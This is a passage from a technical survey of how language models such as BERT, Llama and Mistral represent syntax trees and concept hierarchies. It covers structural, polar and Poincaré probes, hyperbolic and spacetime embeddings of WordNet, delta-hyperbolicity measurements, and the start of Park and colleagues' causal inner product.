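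Coenen and colleagues measured the squared lengths of syntax-tree edges in layer 16 of BERT-large. In an exact Pythagorean embedding, every edge has a squared length of 1. The measured averages ranged from about 1.2 to about 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation, and prepositions were unexpectedly close to the words they relate to. If two successive edges each have a squared length of 1.5 and are perpendicular, the squared distance between their ends is 3, although the tree distance is 2. For the squared distance to be 2, the cosine between the two steps must be −1/3. Either the longer distances are too large or the steps are not perpendicular, and telling which requires the averages for pairs two edges apart.

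Coenen and colleagues also compared BERT with a random branching embedding, the approximate version in which each node lies a random step from its parent. They applied the probe to BERT's vectors for "The field has reserves of 21 million barrels" and plotted the first two principal components. The plot resembled both the exact embedding and a random branching one, but not a control with every word in a random place. This comparison is visual, and it doesn't capture the fact that BERT's average step length varies between relations, which wouldn't happen if the steps were purely random.

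### What a high score leaves open

Suppose we score the truncated embedding of the organism tree, with its three smoothest eigenvectors correctly scaled, as if it came from a probe. The six edges have squared distances of 0.39 or 0.55, and every other pair has a squared distance of at least 1.24. The minimum spanning tree therefore recovers every edge, giving a UUAS of 100 per cent. The rank correlation with the tree distances over all 21 pairs is 0.98. Both scores are well above BERT's, even though the step from organism to animal is not perpendicular to the step from animal to bird.

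An even simpler case is a sentence whose tree is a chain. If its words lie at equal intervals on a straight line, both scores are perfect, even though all the edges are parallel. Only the training loss would penalise the lack of perpendicular edges, because the squared distances from one end of the line grow as 1, 4 and 9 instead of 1, 2 and 3.

The result is informative because the same B has to work for thousands of sentences, including test sentences not used in training. Even a perfect fit to one sentence would mean little, because the steps from head to dependent in a single sentence will usually be linearly independent in 1,024 dimensions, and some linear map turns any linearly independent set of vectors into perpendicular unit vectors. Chi, Hewitt and Manning later extended the probe to a BERT model trained on many languages, and a single map reconstructed tree distances in all the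 languages they examined, according to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022).

The rank of B also limits the claim. With 64 rows, the probe has room for 64 perpendicular steps, enough for an exact Pythagorean embedding of any sentence of up to 65 words. The edges within each such sentence can therefore be perpendicular, but edges in different sentences must share directions. A random branching embedding would also be less reliable in 64 dimensions, where the standard deviation of a squared distance is about 18 per cent of its mean, compared with 3 per cent in 2,048 dimensions. Because B discards part of the model's representation, two steps that are perpendicular after the map may point in similar directions in the model's own coordinates.

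If the probe matched every distance in a sentence, its points would be congruent to the complete, scaled Laplacian embedding of that sentence's tree. A Laplacian embedding is computed from the tree, so its eigenvectors change with each new tree, whereas the probe applies the same matrix B to the model's vectors for every sentence. The probe's success would therefore mean that the model arranges the word vectors of each sentence so that one inner product recovers that sentence's tree.

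The loss depends only on distances, so the arrangement for one sentence can be rotated in any way relative to the arrangement for the next. The model therefore need not have a fixed direction for the smoothest eigenvector.

### Does the probe learn to parse?

The map B is trained on correct trees, so the trees may come from the probe rather than the model. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) asked how a structural probe differs from a small parser. They kept B and replaced only the loss. The new loss adds up the predicted distances along the correct tree and subtracts the total along the current minimum spanning tree, so it is zero when the two trees agree. Placing linked words near each other and all other pairs far apart is enough to bring it to zero.

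On the final layer of multilingual BERT, the parser recovered more edges than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, with a margin of 11.1 percentage points in English. The structural probe had the higher rank correlation in all nine. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues recomputed the distances from each method's recovered tree, the difference in rank correlation nearly vanished, averaging 0.0006 in the parser's favour. They tentatively recommend the edge score, UUAS, because parsing researchers understand it better and nobody had justified the newer rank correlation score.

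A reviewer objected that the parser's loss builds trees into the method, so the parser can't show whether the model contains them. Hall Maudslay and colleagues fairly replied that the structural probe also trains on the same trees, in the form of distances. But the two losses aren't equivalent for studying geometry, because perpendicular edges constrain the distances between all pairs of words, and the parser can succeed without such edges. Hewitt and Manning had similarly defended their design as a test of a strict hypothesis about the whole space, not of syntactic knowledge in general. Still, the comparison shows that the inner product that best recovers the tree differs from the one that best fits its distances, even for the same activations.

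Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, tested whether B can memorise trees by training the probe on randomly generated ones. On BERT-large, the standard probe reached a rank correlation of 0.84 with syntactic distances on test sentences, but only 0.24 with distances in random trees, even on the sentences it had trained on. They suggest that the probe picks up general facts about trees, such as that two nodes one edge from a third are two edges from each other. A linear map of this kind evidently can't fit arbitrary trees, so most of the syntactic score must come from regularities in the activations.

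Their main contribution is to factor B as UDVᵀ, which is possible for any matrix. U and V are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the space, and D is diagonal. U doesn't affect distances, so the probe drops it, rotates the activations by Vᵀ and rescales each coordinate separately. The "orthogonal constraint" applies to V and doesn't require the tree's edges to be perpendicular. The new probe did about as well as the old one. Its correlation was 0.84 for syntax and 0.22 for random trees, the latter slightly lower than the old probe's.

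The advantage is that several probes can share the same rotation, which makes their coordinates comparable. Limisiewicz and Mareček also trained probes for WordNet distances between the nouns in a sentence and between its verbs, and reached a correlation of 0.80. When they trained the probes jointly, the syntax and WordNet probes had no coordinates in common. Coenen and colleagues had found a similar sign of separation between syntax and word senses in BERT. One activation can therefore hold both kinds of hierarchy without interference, at least as far as a linear probe can detect.

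### Adding the type and direction of each edge

The structural probe can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because both have the same undirected tree. The missing information might lie in the difference between the vectors of two linked words. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes this possibility. For example, the vector from a noun to its adjective would encode the relation "adjective modifies noun".

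Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) built the polar probe around this idea in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*. It keeps the structural probe's loss and adds a term that pushes the cosine between two edges' difference vectors towards 1 if the edges have the same type and towards 0 if they have different types. Averaging the difference vectors of each type gives a prototype. A new edge gets the type of the closest prototype, and the sign of the cosine between its difference vector and that prototype gives its direction.

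Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how well angles separate the types by the area under the curve, which is the probability that two edges of the same type have a higher cosine than two of different types. It was 95 per cent for the polar probe, 80 per cent for the raw activations and 74 per cent for the structural probe. On a network with random weights it was 50 per cent, which is chance. The polar probe recovered 70.2 per cent of edges with the right type and direction in BERT-large, 60.6 per cent in Mistral-7B and 62.9 per cent in Llama-2-7B, all at layer 16.

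The structural probe scored below the raw activations, so fitting tree distances doesn't bring out relation types and may even obscure them. Geometry gives a reason to expect some conflict between the two. "The cat chased the mouse" has two edges from a noun to its article. In a Pythagorean embedding these edges are perpendicular, and the two articles, which are four edges apart, have a squared distance of 4. If both edges are instead the same unit vector, as the polar probe's second term requires, they cancel along the path between the articles. The squared distance then falls to 2, the same as between "cat" and "mouse", although the minimum spanning tree remains correct. No map can therefore satisfy both terms exactly for a sentence that uses a relation twice, and the polar probe has to compromise between giving each edge its own direction and giving all edges of the same type a shared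 one.

### Nonsense words

A probe could also succeed by using meaning, since words like "bird" and "sang" often belong together whatever the grammar of the sentence. To test for this, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, wrote sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They took sentences with known trees and replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that had matching endings, which left the trees unchanged. They then tested probes trained on ordinary English on these sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT.

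Every score fell. The small parser lost an average of 15.4 percentage points of UUAS, but with BERT it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored the structural probe by rank correlation and compared it with a baseline that predicts the most common tree for a sentence of that length, regardless of the words. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. With GPT-2, the probe did slightly worse than linking each word to the next.

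They conclude that existing probes draw on meaning and so can't support claims about syntax, but not that the models lack syntax. Training a probe on ordinary sentences does nothing to discourage it from using semantic cues, and they would have preferred to train on nonsense too but had too few invented words. The invented words may also disturb the model itself, since it has to assemble them from unfamiliar sequences of tokens. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, but it does show that on ordinary text part of the score comes from meaning, and that for the structural probe what remains is small compared with what a guess from sentence length achieves.

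### Words that stand close together

Linking each word to the next recovers nearly half of all edges in the Penn Treebank, so a probe can score well by treating neighbours as linked. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, measured this bias in the structural and polar probes. They trained the probes at layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large on 11,827 English sentences from the web, then tested them on natural text and on 80,000 generated sentences that varied one factor at a time. Some generated sentences added adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", to separate the subject from the verb without introducing another noun.

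A distance of three words between subject and verb was enough to lower accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Depth also mattered. In natural text, the probes did no better than the raw activations for heads ten levels down in the tree. The predictability of the words had little effect. The 2025 paper infers from this that probes should handle nonsense better than long or deep dependencies. This only partly answers the Jabberwocky result, because a surprising English word still has a familiar meaning, unlike an invented word.

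The polar probe made more errors when a noun came between the subject and the verb. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", it tended to attach the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet". Errors were more frequent when the two nouns agreed in number, and more frequent still when the verb had the wrong form. Hewitt's blog post had shown four sentences in which BERT-large kept subject and verb close despite intervening nouns, although the trees were wrong elsewhere. The results are compatible, since the later polar probe study found the problem less severe in BERT.

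One reason for the difference may be that BERT processes a whole sentence at once, while Llama-2 and Mistral process it from left to right, so a word's activation can't depend on what follows it. The tree distance from "bird" to "fish" is 2 in "The bird knew the fish" and 3 in "The bird knew the fish slept", but a left-to-right model has the same activations for these two words in both sentences. No probe that uses only these two activations can get both distances right, so part of the error in such models is unavoidable, however well they encode grammar.

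Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest other reasons for the failures. Most dependencies in the training text join neighbouring words, which biases B towards short links. The models may also encode syntax imperfectly, or in a curved form that a linear map distorts. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) replaced the linear map with a kernel, a function that computes inner products after a non-linear transformation, and the Poincaré probe uses hyperbolic space. The linear probes were still far more accurate than simply linking neighbouring words, so the distance between words in the sentence explains only part of their success.

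### One relation at a time

An overall score hides differences between kinds of edge. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (August 2026), Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues therefore computed the share of recovered edges separately for each of 42 grammatical relations. They trained structural probes with 64 rows on the Penn Treebank, at successive stages of five models: BERT-base, DeBERTa-v3-base, ModernBERT-base, GPT-2-base and GPT-J-6B.

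The easiest relations involve small sets of words in fixed patterns, such as the auxiliary in "was eaten". The hardest relations join two clauses, as in "The bird sang because the fish slept", where the edge runs from "sang" to "slept". Some relations that occur about equally often have very different scores, so frequency does not explain the difference. In all five models, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance between the two linked words, then levelled off.

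The variety of the governing words, or heads, mattered too. Vigneaux and colleagues measure it with an entropy that discounts similar words. Suppose a relation has two possible heads, each occurring half the time. If their word vectors are perpendicular, the entropy is 1 bit. If the cosine between the vectors is 0.9, the entropy is −log₂(0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.07 bits, because the two words count as almost the same.

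A regression on BERT-base used this entropy, together with the mean and spread of the logarithm of linear distance, to explain 74 per cent of the variance between relations in the share of edges recovered. One additional bit of entropy lowered the predicted share by 8 percentage points, and doubling all the linear distances in a relation lowered it by about 17 points, calculated with natural logarithms. The variety of the dependent words had no comparable effect. When Vigneaux and colleagues repeated the analysis on a version of RoBERTa trained on shuffled sentences, none of the results reappeared, so they depend on word order and not just on which words occur together.

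A Pythagorean embedding treats all edges alike, whichever words they join. The probes recover a less abstract structure, in which an edge is easier to find if it is short and its head comes from a narrow group of similar words. These differences between edges may come from the model, the probe or both. Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe at each stage and studied only English, and they point out that nobody has shown that models use the structure these probes detect.

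## Hyperbolic embeddings and hyperbolic probes, 2017 to 2026

The arrangements described so far lie in flat space. There, the squared distances between points can equal the distances in a branching tree, but the plain distances cannot, and an exact match for n nodes takes n − 1 dimensions. In hyperbolic space, two dimensions are enough to bring plain distances as close to the tree distances as one likes, if the coordinates have enough digits. The evidence that trained language models use hyperbolic space is weak.

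### Room for branching

If every node of a tree has two children, there are 1,024 nodes at depth 10. On a circle of radius 10 in flat space, which is about 63 units long, each of these nodes would have 0.06 units. In a hyperbolic plane with curvature −1, a circle of radius r has length 2π sinh r, which is about 69,000 units for r = 10. Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, base their case for hyperbolic space on this growth, since length increases exponentially with radius just as the number of nodes increases exponentially with depth.

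The Poincaré disc is a map of the hyperbolic plane onto the inside of a circle of radius 1. It preserves angles but shrinks lengths towards the rim, which is infinitely far from the centre. The hyperbolic distance between points x and y of the disc is

d(x, y) = arcosh(1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²))),

where arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. The same formula holds in the Poincaré ball, which has more dimensions.

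In this example, plant is at the centre, and flower and tree are equally far from it in perpendicular directions. The table compares the direct distance between the siblings with the length of the path through plant.

| Radius of flower and tree on the disc | Path through plant | Direct distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 1.68 | 76% |
| 0.9 | 5.89 | 5.20 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 10.59 | 9.89 | 93% |
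| 0.999 | 15.20 | 14.51 | 95% |

If two siblings are the same distance from a parent at the centre, and at a right angle to each other, the straight line between them in flat space is always 71 per cent as long as the path through the parent. In the disc, the direct route saves at most 0.69 units however long that path is, so for siblings far from the centre the two routes are almost equal in length, as they would be in a tree. A smaller angle raises the limit, to 4.9 units at 10 degrees, for example, but even that saving is negligible if the path is long enough.

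Making the curvature more negative has the same effect as lengthening the edges. *Shedding Light on Problems with Hyperbolic Graph Learning* (2024) gives the example of a star with edges of length 1 and leaves 120 degrees apart. The distance between two leaves is √3 in flat space, and as the curvature becomes more negative it approaches the tree distance, 2, but never reaches it. Two points in hyperbolic space have only one midpoint, as in flat space, so the proof that plain distances can't match a branching tree exactly still applies.

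### Sarkar's construction

Rik Sarkar published an algorithm in 2011 that embeds any tree in the disc. De Sa, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings*, describe and extend it. One first chooses a hyperbolic length τ for every edge. The root goes at the centre, and its children go at equal angles on a circle of hyperbolic radius τ, which has radius (e^τ − 1)/(e^τ + 1) on the disc. For each node that already has a position, the algorithm then

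1. reflects the disc so that the node moves to the centre, which also moves its parent;
2. places the node's children on a circle of hyperbolic radius τ, so that the children and the parent's direction divide the full turn equally;
3. reflects everything back.

These reflections preserve hyperbolic distances, so every edge has length τ. Dividing a distance by τ gives an estimate of the tree distance.

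With τ = 3, plant and animal lie on opposite sides of organism at radius 0.905 on the disc, and the four leaves lie at radius 0.993. After division by 3, the distances from flower to tree, animal and bird are 1.90, 2.90 and 3.81, compared with 2, 3 and 4 in the hierarchy. All the distances are therefore within 5 per cent of their targets in two dimensions, whereas the Pythagorean embedding, which is exact for squared distances, needs six.

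Sarkar's construction places nodes outwards from the root and uses no eigenvectors. Each node's position depends only on the nodes above it and on how many children they have. The running time is proportional to the number of nodes.

### Learning the positions

Sarkar's construction needs the complete tree. Nickel and Kiela's method learns from pairs of related items, such as bird and animal, and uses gradient descent to bring the items in each pair close together in a Poincaré ball. All points start near the centre. For the first ten passes through the data, the learning rate is a tenth of its usual value, so that the points can settle into good directions before they move outwards. At every step the method multiplies the ordinary gradient by (1 − ‖θ‖²)²/4, where θ is the point's position. This factor falls from 0.25 at the centre to 0.009 at radius 0.9, because a step of the same Euclidean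 length covers a much greater hyperbolic distance near the rim. If a point leaves the ball, the method returns it to just inside the rim.

Nickel and Kiela trained on WordNet's nouns and linked each noun to all its ancestors, not just its parent. They measured success by mean average precision (MAP), which is computed by ranking the other nouns by their distance from each noun. It equals 1 if the related nouns always come before the unrelated ones. MAP rewards a different property from the one Sarkar's construction provides, because it depends only on the order of the distances and because bird should be close to both animal and organism, although its tree distances to them differ.

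In Nickel and Kiela's experiment on the WordNet noun hierarchy, Euclidean embeddings with 200 dimensions reached a MAP of 0.168, while Poincaré ball embeddings with five dimensions reached 0.823. Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, reran the experiment with Nickel and Kiela's released code and obtained very different scores for the Euclidean embeddings.

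| MAP on WordNet nouns | 5 dimensions | 20 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Nickel and Kiela | 0.024 | 0.087 | 0.140 | 0.168 |
| Flat, Bansal and Benton | 0.027 | 0.112 | 0.889 | 0.922 |
| Poincaré, Nickel and Kiela | 0.823 | 0.855 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Poincaré, Bansal and Benton | 0.856 | 0.891 | 0.893 | 0.893 |

Nickel and Kiela attributed the difference to a regularisation method in their original flat runs. Bansal and Benton suspect that it confined the flat vectors to a ball of radius 1, a limit that the Poincaré model requires but flat space does not. When they imposed that limit, the scores fell almost to the published level, and when they raised it to 5, the scores recovered completely. They did not repeat a second experiment, in which flat space had also done worse at predicting links held out of training (0.490 against 0.855 with 200 dimensions).

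The advantage of hyperbolic space on this task is therefore very large with 5 or 20 dimensions but gone by about 50. Bansal and Benton point out that BERT-base uses 768. A language model has little need to save dimensions this way, at least for a hierarchy the size of WordNet.

### Dimensions against digits

De Sa and colleagues adapted Sarkar's construction to WordNet, which has more edges than a tree, and reached a MAP of 0.989 in two dimensions. However, they needed almost 500 bits for each coordinate, while ordinary computer arithmetic uses 32 or 64.

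The cause is the crowding at the rim. A point at hyperbolic distance d from the centre lies only about 2e^(−d) from the rim of the disc, and the computer must not round that gap to zero. The number of bits therefore grows in proportion to d, whereas in flat space it would grow with the logarithm of d. The edges also have to be long for the distances to be accurate. De Sa and colleagues guarantee that no two distances are stretched by factors that differ by more than 1 + ε if

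τ = 2 · ((1 + ε)/ε) · log(2m/π),

where m is the largest number of neighbours of any node. For the organism tree, m is 3, and a guarantee of 10 per cent requires edges of length 14.2. Flower would then lie about a million-millionth of a unit from the rim. The guarantee is cautious, since edges of length 3 already achieve 5 per cent on this tree.

The total number of bits grows in proportion to the longest path in the tree but only with the logarithm of m, so wide, shallow trees need few bits and long chains need many. De Sa and colleagues prove that no other construction in the hyperbolic plane can avoid this growth. More dimensions help with wide trees, because a node's children can spread over a sphere instead of a circle, which allows shorter edges. On WordNet, using ten dimensions reduced the requirement from almost 500 bits to 32. Adding dimensions beyond about log m does not improve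 their bound further.

The Pythagorean embedding uses many dimensions and little precision, the opposite of Sarkar's construction. The largest connected part of WordNet's noun graph has 74,374 nodes. Embedding a tree on those nodes exactly takes 74,373 dimensions, but each coordinate is 0 or 1, so it needs only one bit. Language models have thousands of dimensions and typically 16 bits per coordinate, which makes them closer to the Pythagorean embedding than to Sarkar's.

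An embedding's accuracy also depends on whether its plain or squared distances are compared with the tree distances. De Sa and colleagues write that trees can't be embedded in Euclidean space with arbitrarily low distortion, whatever the number of dimensions, and their distortion uses plain distances. By the same measure, the Pythagorean embedding of the organism tree has an average error of 27 per cent, against 3 per cent for Sarkar's with τ = 3. But the Pythagorean embedding's squared distances match the tree distances exactly, so the theorem is no objection to perpendicular edges.

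### Eigenvectors in hyperbolic space

The hyperbolic and spectral accounts of hierarchies overlap. Sarkar's construction and gradient training do not involve a spectrum, but De Sa and colleagues also give a method that uses an eigendecomposition to recover a set of hyperbolic points from the distances between them.

The method uses another model of hyperbolic space, the hyperboloid. Each point has an extra coordinate x₀, with x₀² − ‖x‖² = 1, and distances satisfy

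cosh d(x, y) = x₀y₀ − x · y.

Let u be the vector of the points' extra coordinates, X the matrix whose rows are their remaining coordinates, and Y the matrix of the hyperbolic cosines of all the pairwise distances. Then Y = uuᵀ − XXᵀ. One can always move the points so that Xᵀu = 0 without changing their distances. Then u is an eigenvector of Y with a positive eigenvalue, and all other nonzero eigenvalues are negative. The unit eigenvectors for the negative eigenvalues, scaled by the square roots of those eigenvalues' absolute values, give X up to rotation or reflection.

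This is hyperbolic multidimensional scaling. Its flat counterpart, classical multidimensional scaling, uses principal component analysis. If the tree distances are treated as squared distances, the classical method recovers the complete, scaled Laplacian embedding. The choice between curved and flat space is therefore independent of the choice between spectral and direct construction.

Dropping the components with the smallest eigenvalues gives the best low-dimensional approximation in flat space, but it may not in hyperbolic space. De Sa and colleagues instead search for a good hyperbolic subspace by gradient descent, which can get stuck in a local optimum. The hyperbolic method also needs high numerical precision. On an evolutionary tree of mosses with 344 nodes, its average distortion was only 0.039, but its MAP was 0.675 in ordinary arithmetic and became perfect with 512 bits.

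### The Poincaré probe

All these methods place a known hierarchy in a space chosen in advance. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, asked instead whether BERT's own activations fit a hyperbolic space better than a flat one. They replaced the flat space of the structural probe for dependency trees with a 64-dimensional Poincaré ball.

A linear map first reduces each activation to a vector v of 64 numbers. The exponential map then turns v into a point in the ball by keeping its direction and changing its length from r to tanh r, which is always below 1. Chen and colleagues then apply a second linear map, which they call theoretically redundant but use to stabilise training. They keep the structural probe's separate losses for distance and depth but compute both from squared hyperbolic distances.

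| Representation | Edges recovered, flat | Edges recovered, Poincaré | Root found, flat | Root found, Poincaré |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8% | 25.8% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 79.8% | 86.5% | 88.4% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 88.0% | 91.3% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 85.9% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

The Poincaré probe recovered more edges than the flat probe from every representation except ELMo's context-free layer 0. Chen and colleagues infer from this that the Poincaré probe is more sensitive to syntax without being a better parser. The gains were greater for long sentences and for probes with few dimensions. As they reduced the curvature towards zero, the scores approached those of the flat probe, which suggests that the curvature itself helps to recover edges.

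Curvature can't explain the gains in finding the root. In the Poincaré ball, the distance from the centre to the image of v is 2‖v‖, so the squared distance is 4‖v‖². Doubling a flat probe's linear map gives the same number. The two depth probes can therefore make the same predictions, and the gain of 3.3 percentage points on BERT-base must come from differences in training. The gains in finding edges are of similar size, between 2.6 and 4.2 points, so they may also reflect differences in training.

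Squared distances are also hard to reconcile with the reason for using a hyperbolic probe. Hyperbolic space suits trees because its plain distances can approximate tree distances, yet Chen and colleagues followed Hewitt and Manning in fitting squared ones. If two edges of length 1 are perpendicular in the hyperbolic plane, the squared distance between their ends is 2.29, rather than the tree distance of 2. The angle would have to be about 82 degrees to give exactly 2. A better fit for this probe therefore suggests that moderately curving the flat geometry helps, not that BERT arranges words as Sarkar's construction would.

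An experiment in Chen and colleagues' appendix bears on whether the advantage comes from BERT or from the probe. They added a recurrent layer to both probes, which lets them learn to parse, and trained them to fit distance and depth together. The hyperbolic probe then recovered 74.1 per cent of edges on ELMo's layer 0, and the flat one 68.4 per cent. The vectors in that layer contain no syntax trees, so hyperbolic space may have helped simply because it is a convenient space for a learner to output trees in. On ELMo's layer 1, however, the flat probe did slightly better. Chen and colleagues write that they can't conclude that the syntactic subspace is hyperbolic.

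### Measuring how tree-like a set of distances is

Measuring delta-hyperbolicity requires no training and no correct tree. Four points can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and each division gives a sum of the distances within its two pairs. The delta of the four points is half the difference between the largest and second-largest sums. Gilbert and Yim (2024) trace this definition through several variants in *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average*.

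In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. For flower, tree, bird and fish, pairing the siblings gives 2 + 2 = 4, and each of the other two pairings gives 4 + 4 = 8, so delta is 0. For the corners of a flat square with sides of length 1, the sums are 2, 2 and 2.83, so delta is 0.41. As the square grows, its delta grows without limit. *Coresets for Farthest Point Problems in Hyperbolic Space* (2025) notes that in the Poincaré ball delta is never more than log 3, or about 1.1, however far apart the points are. It also cites a theorem that any n points with a small delta lie close to some tree, with each distance off by at most a constant times delta times log n.

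*Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites measured delta values of about 0.08 to 0.12 for the token embeddings of several large models. It also reports that frequent, abstract tokens cluster near the origin and rare, specific ones lie further out. The survey presents both findings as evidence that hyperbolic geometry suits language models. But the second fits a flat geometry equally well, since a Pythagorean embedding with the root at the origin also places specific concepts further out than general ones.

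In September 2026, Yang, Hu and colleagues extended the measurements to hidden activations in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*. They ran ten open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families on prompts about mathematics, code, common sense and truthfulness. For every prompt and layer, they sampled 2,000 sets of four tokens, estimated delta from the Euclidean distances, and divided it by the largest distance between any two tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, the median ratio was about 0.995 in the middle layers and between 0.55 and 0.68 in the last. On code prompts, a version of the model specialised for code had a median of 0.44 in the last layer, compared with 0.68 for the base model. They conclude that the final layers are more tree-like than the middle ones and that specialised training can make them more so.

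The medians that Yang and colleagues report can't come from the paper's formula. The triangle inequality limits delta to half the diameter, and for Euclidean distances Ptolemy's inequality lowers the limit to about 0.29 of the diameter, the value for a square. Every reported median is at least 0.31. A missing factor of 2 wouldn't explain this, because it would raise the limit only to 0.59. The differences between layers and models may reflect something real, but we can't interpret them as differences in resemblance to a tree without knowing what the code computed.

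### Why a low delta is not enough

Points in flat space can have a delta of zero, even when delta is computed correctly. For any four corners of a regular simplex, the three sums of distances used to compute delta are equal, so delta is 0. Siblings that form a regular simplex in flat space therefore count as perfectly tree-like, as do points on a straight line.

Random vectors come close to this in high dimensions. Gilbert and Yim found that points from a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution have an average delta near zero relative to their distances, even though the space is Euclidean. This happens because the distances are all nearly equal. In 2,048 dimensions, with independent coordinates of equal variance, the average delta is about 0.7 per cent of a typical distance. The maximum over many sets of four points is several times higher, so it matters whether a study reports an average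 or a maximum. A low delta in a language model is informative only if it is lower than that of random vectors of the same dimension and similar spread.

Gilbert and Yim also show that definitions of hyperbolicity that are equivalent in the worst case, up to a constant factor, are not equivalent on average. One definition requires triangles to be thin, meaning that each side stays close to the other two. If triangles are thin on average, delta is low on average, but the converse fails. For example, three random points in high dimensions form a nearly equilateral triangle, which is far from thin because the midpoint of each side is 0.43 side lengths from the nearest point of the other two. We can therefore learn little from a low average delta about the space between the points, which is where flat and hyperbolic geometry differ.

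Delta can also be above 0 when an embedding encodes a tree. In the Pythagorean embedding, the Euclidean distances between the four nodes of the chain flower, plant, organism and animal are 1, √2 and √3, which gives a delta of 0.05. With squared distances, the two largest sums are equal, so delta is 0. To test for the geometry that structural probes are designed to find, one would have to apply the four-point formula to squared distances.

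None of these scores shows which distance the model uses in its computations. Yang and colleagues tested whether the Euclidean distances between activations resemble distances in a tree, and did not measure hyperbolic distance. The last layer of an ordinary language model scores tokens by inner products, and no part of that calculation corresponds to the arcosh formula for hyperbolic distance. Park and colleagues also describe hierarchy through inner products, in a Euclidean space after whitening. An intervention would give better evidence of hyperbolic computation. One could move an activation from one concept to another along a hyperbolic shortest path and along a straight line, and check which path gives more sensible intermediate predictions.

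### WordNet in spacetime

De Sa and colleagues' hyperboloid is a surface in Minkowski spacetime, the geometry of special relativity. *The Geometry of Meaning* (Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues, 2025) uses the spacetime itself, with one dimension of time and two of space, and stores the hierarchy in causal order instead of distances. Each noun is an event. If a bird is an animal, "bird" must come late enough for a signal from "animal" to reach it at the speed of light, so the time between them must exceed their distance in space. This relation has a direction, so it records which noun is more general, whereas Nickel and Kiela have to read that from the distance to the centre because hyperbolic distance is symmetric.

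The algorithm gives every noun a random position in space and a time of zero. For each pair that violates the causal order, it moves the more specific noun to a later time, repeating this until no violations remain. To find a noun's parent, the algorithm picks, from all the nouns that could have sent it a signal, the one separated from it by the least proper time, √(t² − s²), where t is the difference in time and s the distance in space. This recovers the full line of ancestors for about 90 per cent of nouns. The algorithm then moves each misplaced noun almost exactly onto the path of a light signal from its parent, and repeats the check until every line of ancestors is correct.

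Anabalón and colleagues report a perfect result for 82,115 nouns after about eight hours on a desktop computer. They had first reduced WordNet to one line of ancestors per noun, and they acknowledge that this makes direct comparison with the hyperbolic scores unfair. In the smaller mammal hierarchy of 1,182 nouns, they also handled a noun with two parents by moving the parents to within a millionth of a unit of each other in proper time.

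The result shows that three coordinates per noun can store a large taxonomy, much as Sarkar's construction does with two, if the hierarchy is already known and the positions can be chosen freely. The coordinates do not preserve tree distances, and the random positions in space carry no information about meaning except where the repairs changed them. Anabalón and colleagues suggest that language models could benefit from such a representation, but they measured no model's vectors, so their result is not evidence of how existing models arrange concepts.

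## Categories as simplices and subcategories as orthogonal directions, 2024

Hyperbolic and spacetime embeddings place a known hierarchy in a space the researcher has chosen, whereas Park and colleagues studied how existing models represent hierarchies. They defined what a vector for "animal" should do, derived the geometry that follows, and looked for it in Gemma-2B and Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. Their paper appeared in June 2024 and was presented at the ICLR conference in April 2025. They claim that a category such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} forms a polytope, in many cases a simplex, and that the step from a concept to a narrower one is perpendicular to the broader concept's vector.

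### Steering without side effects

Park and colleagues define a concept as a variable through which the text influences the next word. A binary feature indicates whether the next word has an attribute, such as being an animal. A contrast compares two attributes, such as mammal and bird. One attribute is subordinate to another if its tokens are a subset of the other's.

A vector represents a feature if adding it to the last hidden activation makes the feature more likely without changing other concepts. In earlier work, Park and his co-authors applied the second condition only to causally separable concepts, meaning concepts that can vary independently. Sex and language are an example, since "king", "queen" and their French equivalents cover all four combinations. Animal and mammal are not causally separable, because every mammal is an animal. A vector that favoured animals, and especially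 mammals, could therefore pass the older test. The 2024 paper also requires subordinate concepts to stay unchanged, so steering towards "animal" must not alter the odds of a mammal against a bird.

Suppose "dog", "eagle" and "oak" have scores of 2, 1 and 2, which give probabilities of 42, 16 and 42 per cent. Adding a vector that raises both animals' scores by 2 changes the probabilities to 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Both animals become more likely, but "dog" is still 2.7 times as likely as "eagle".

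### The causal inner product

To compare steering vectors with unembedding vectors, Park and colleagues use what they call the causal inner product, under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. With u(y) for the unembedding vector of token y, they pass to new coordinates

g(y) = A(u(y) − u₀),

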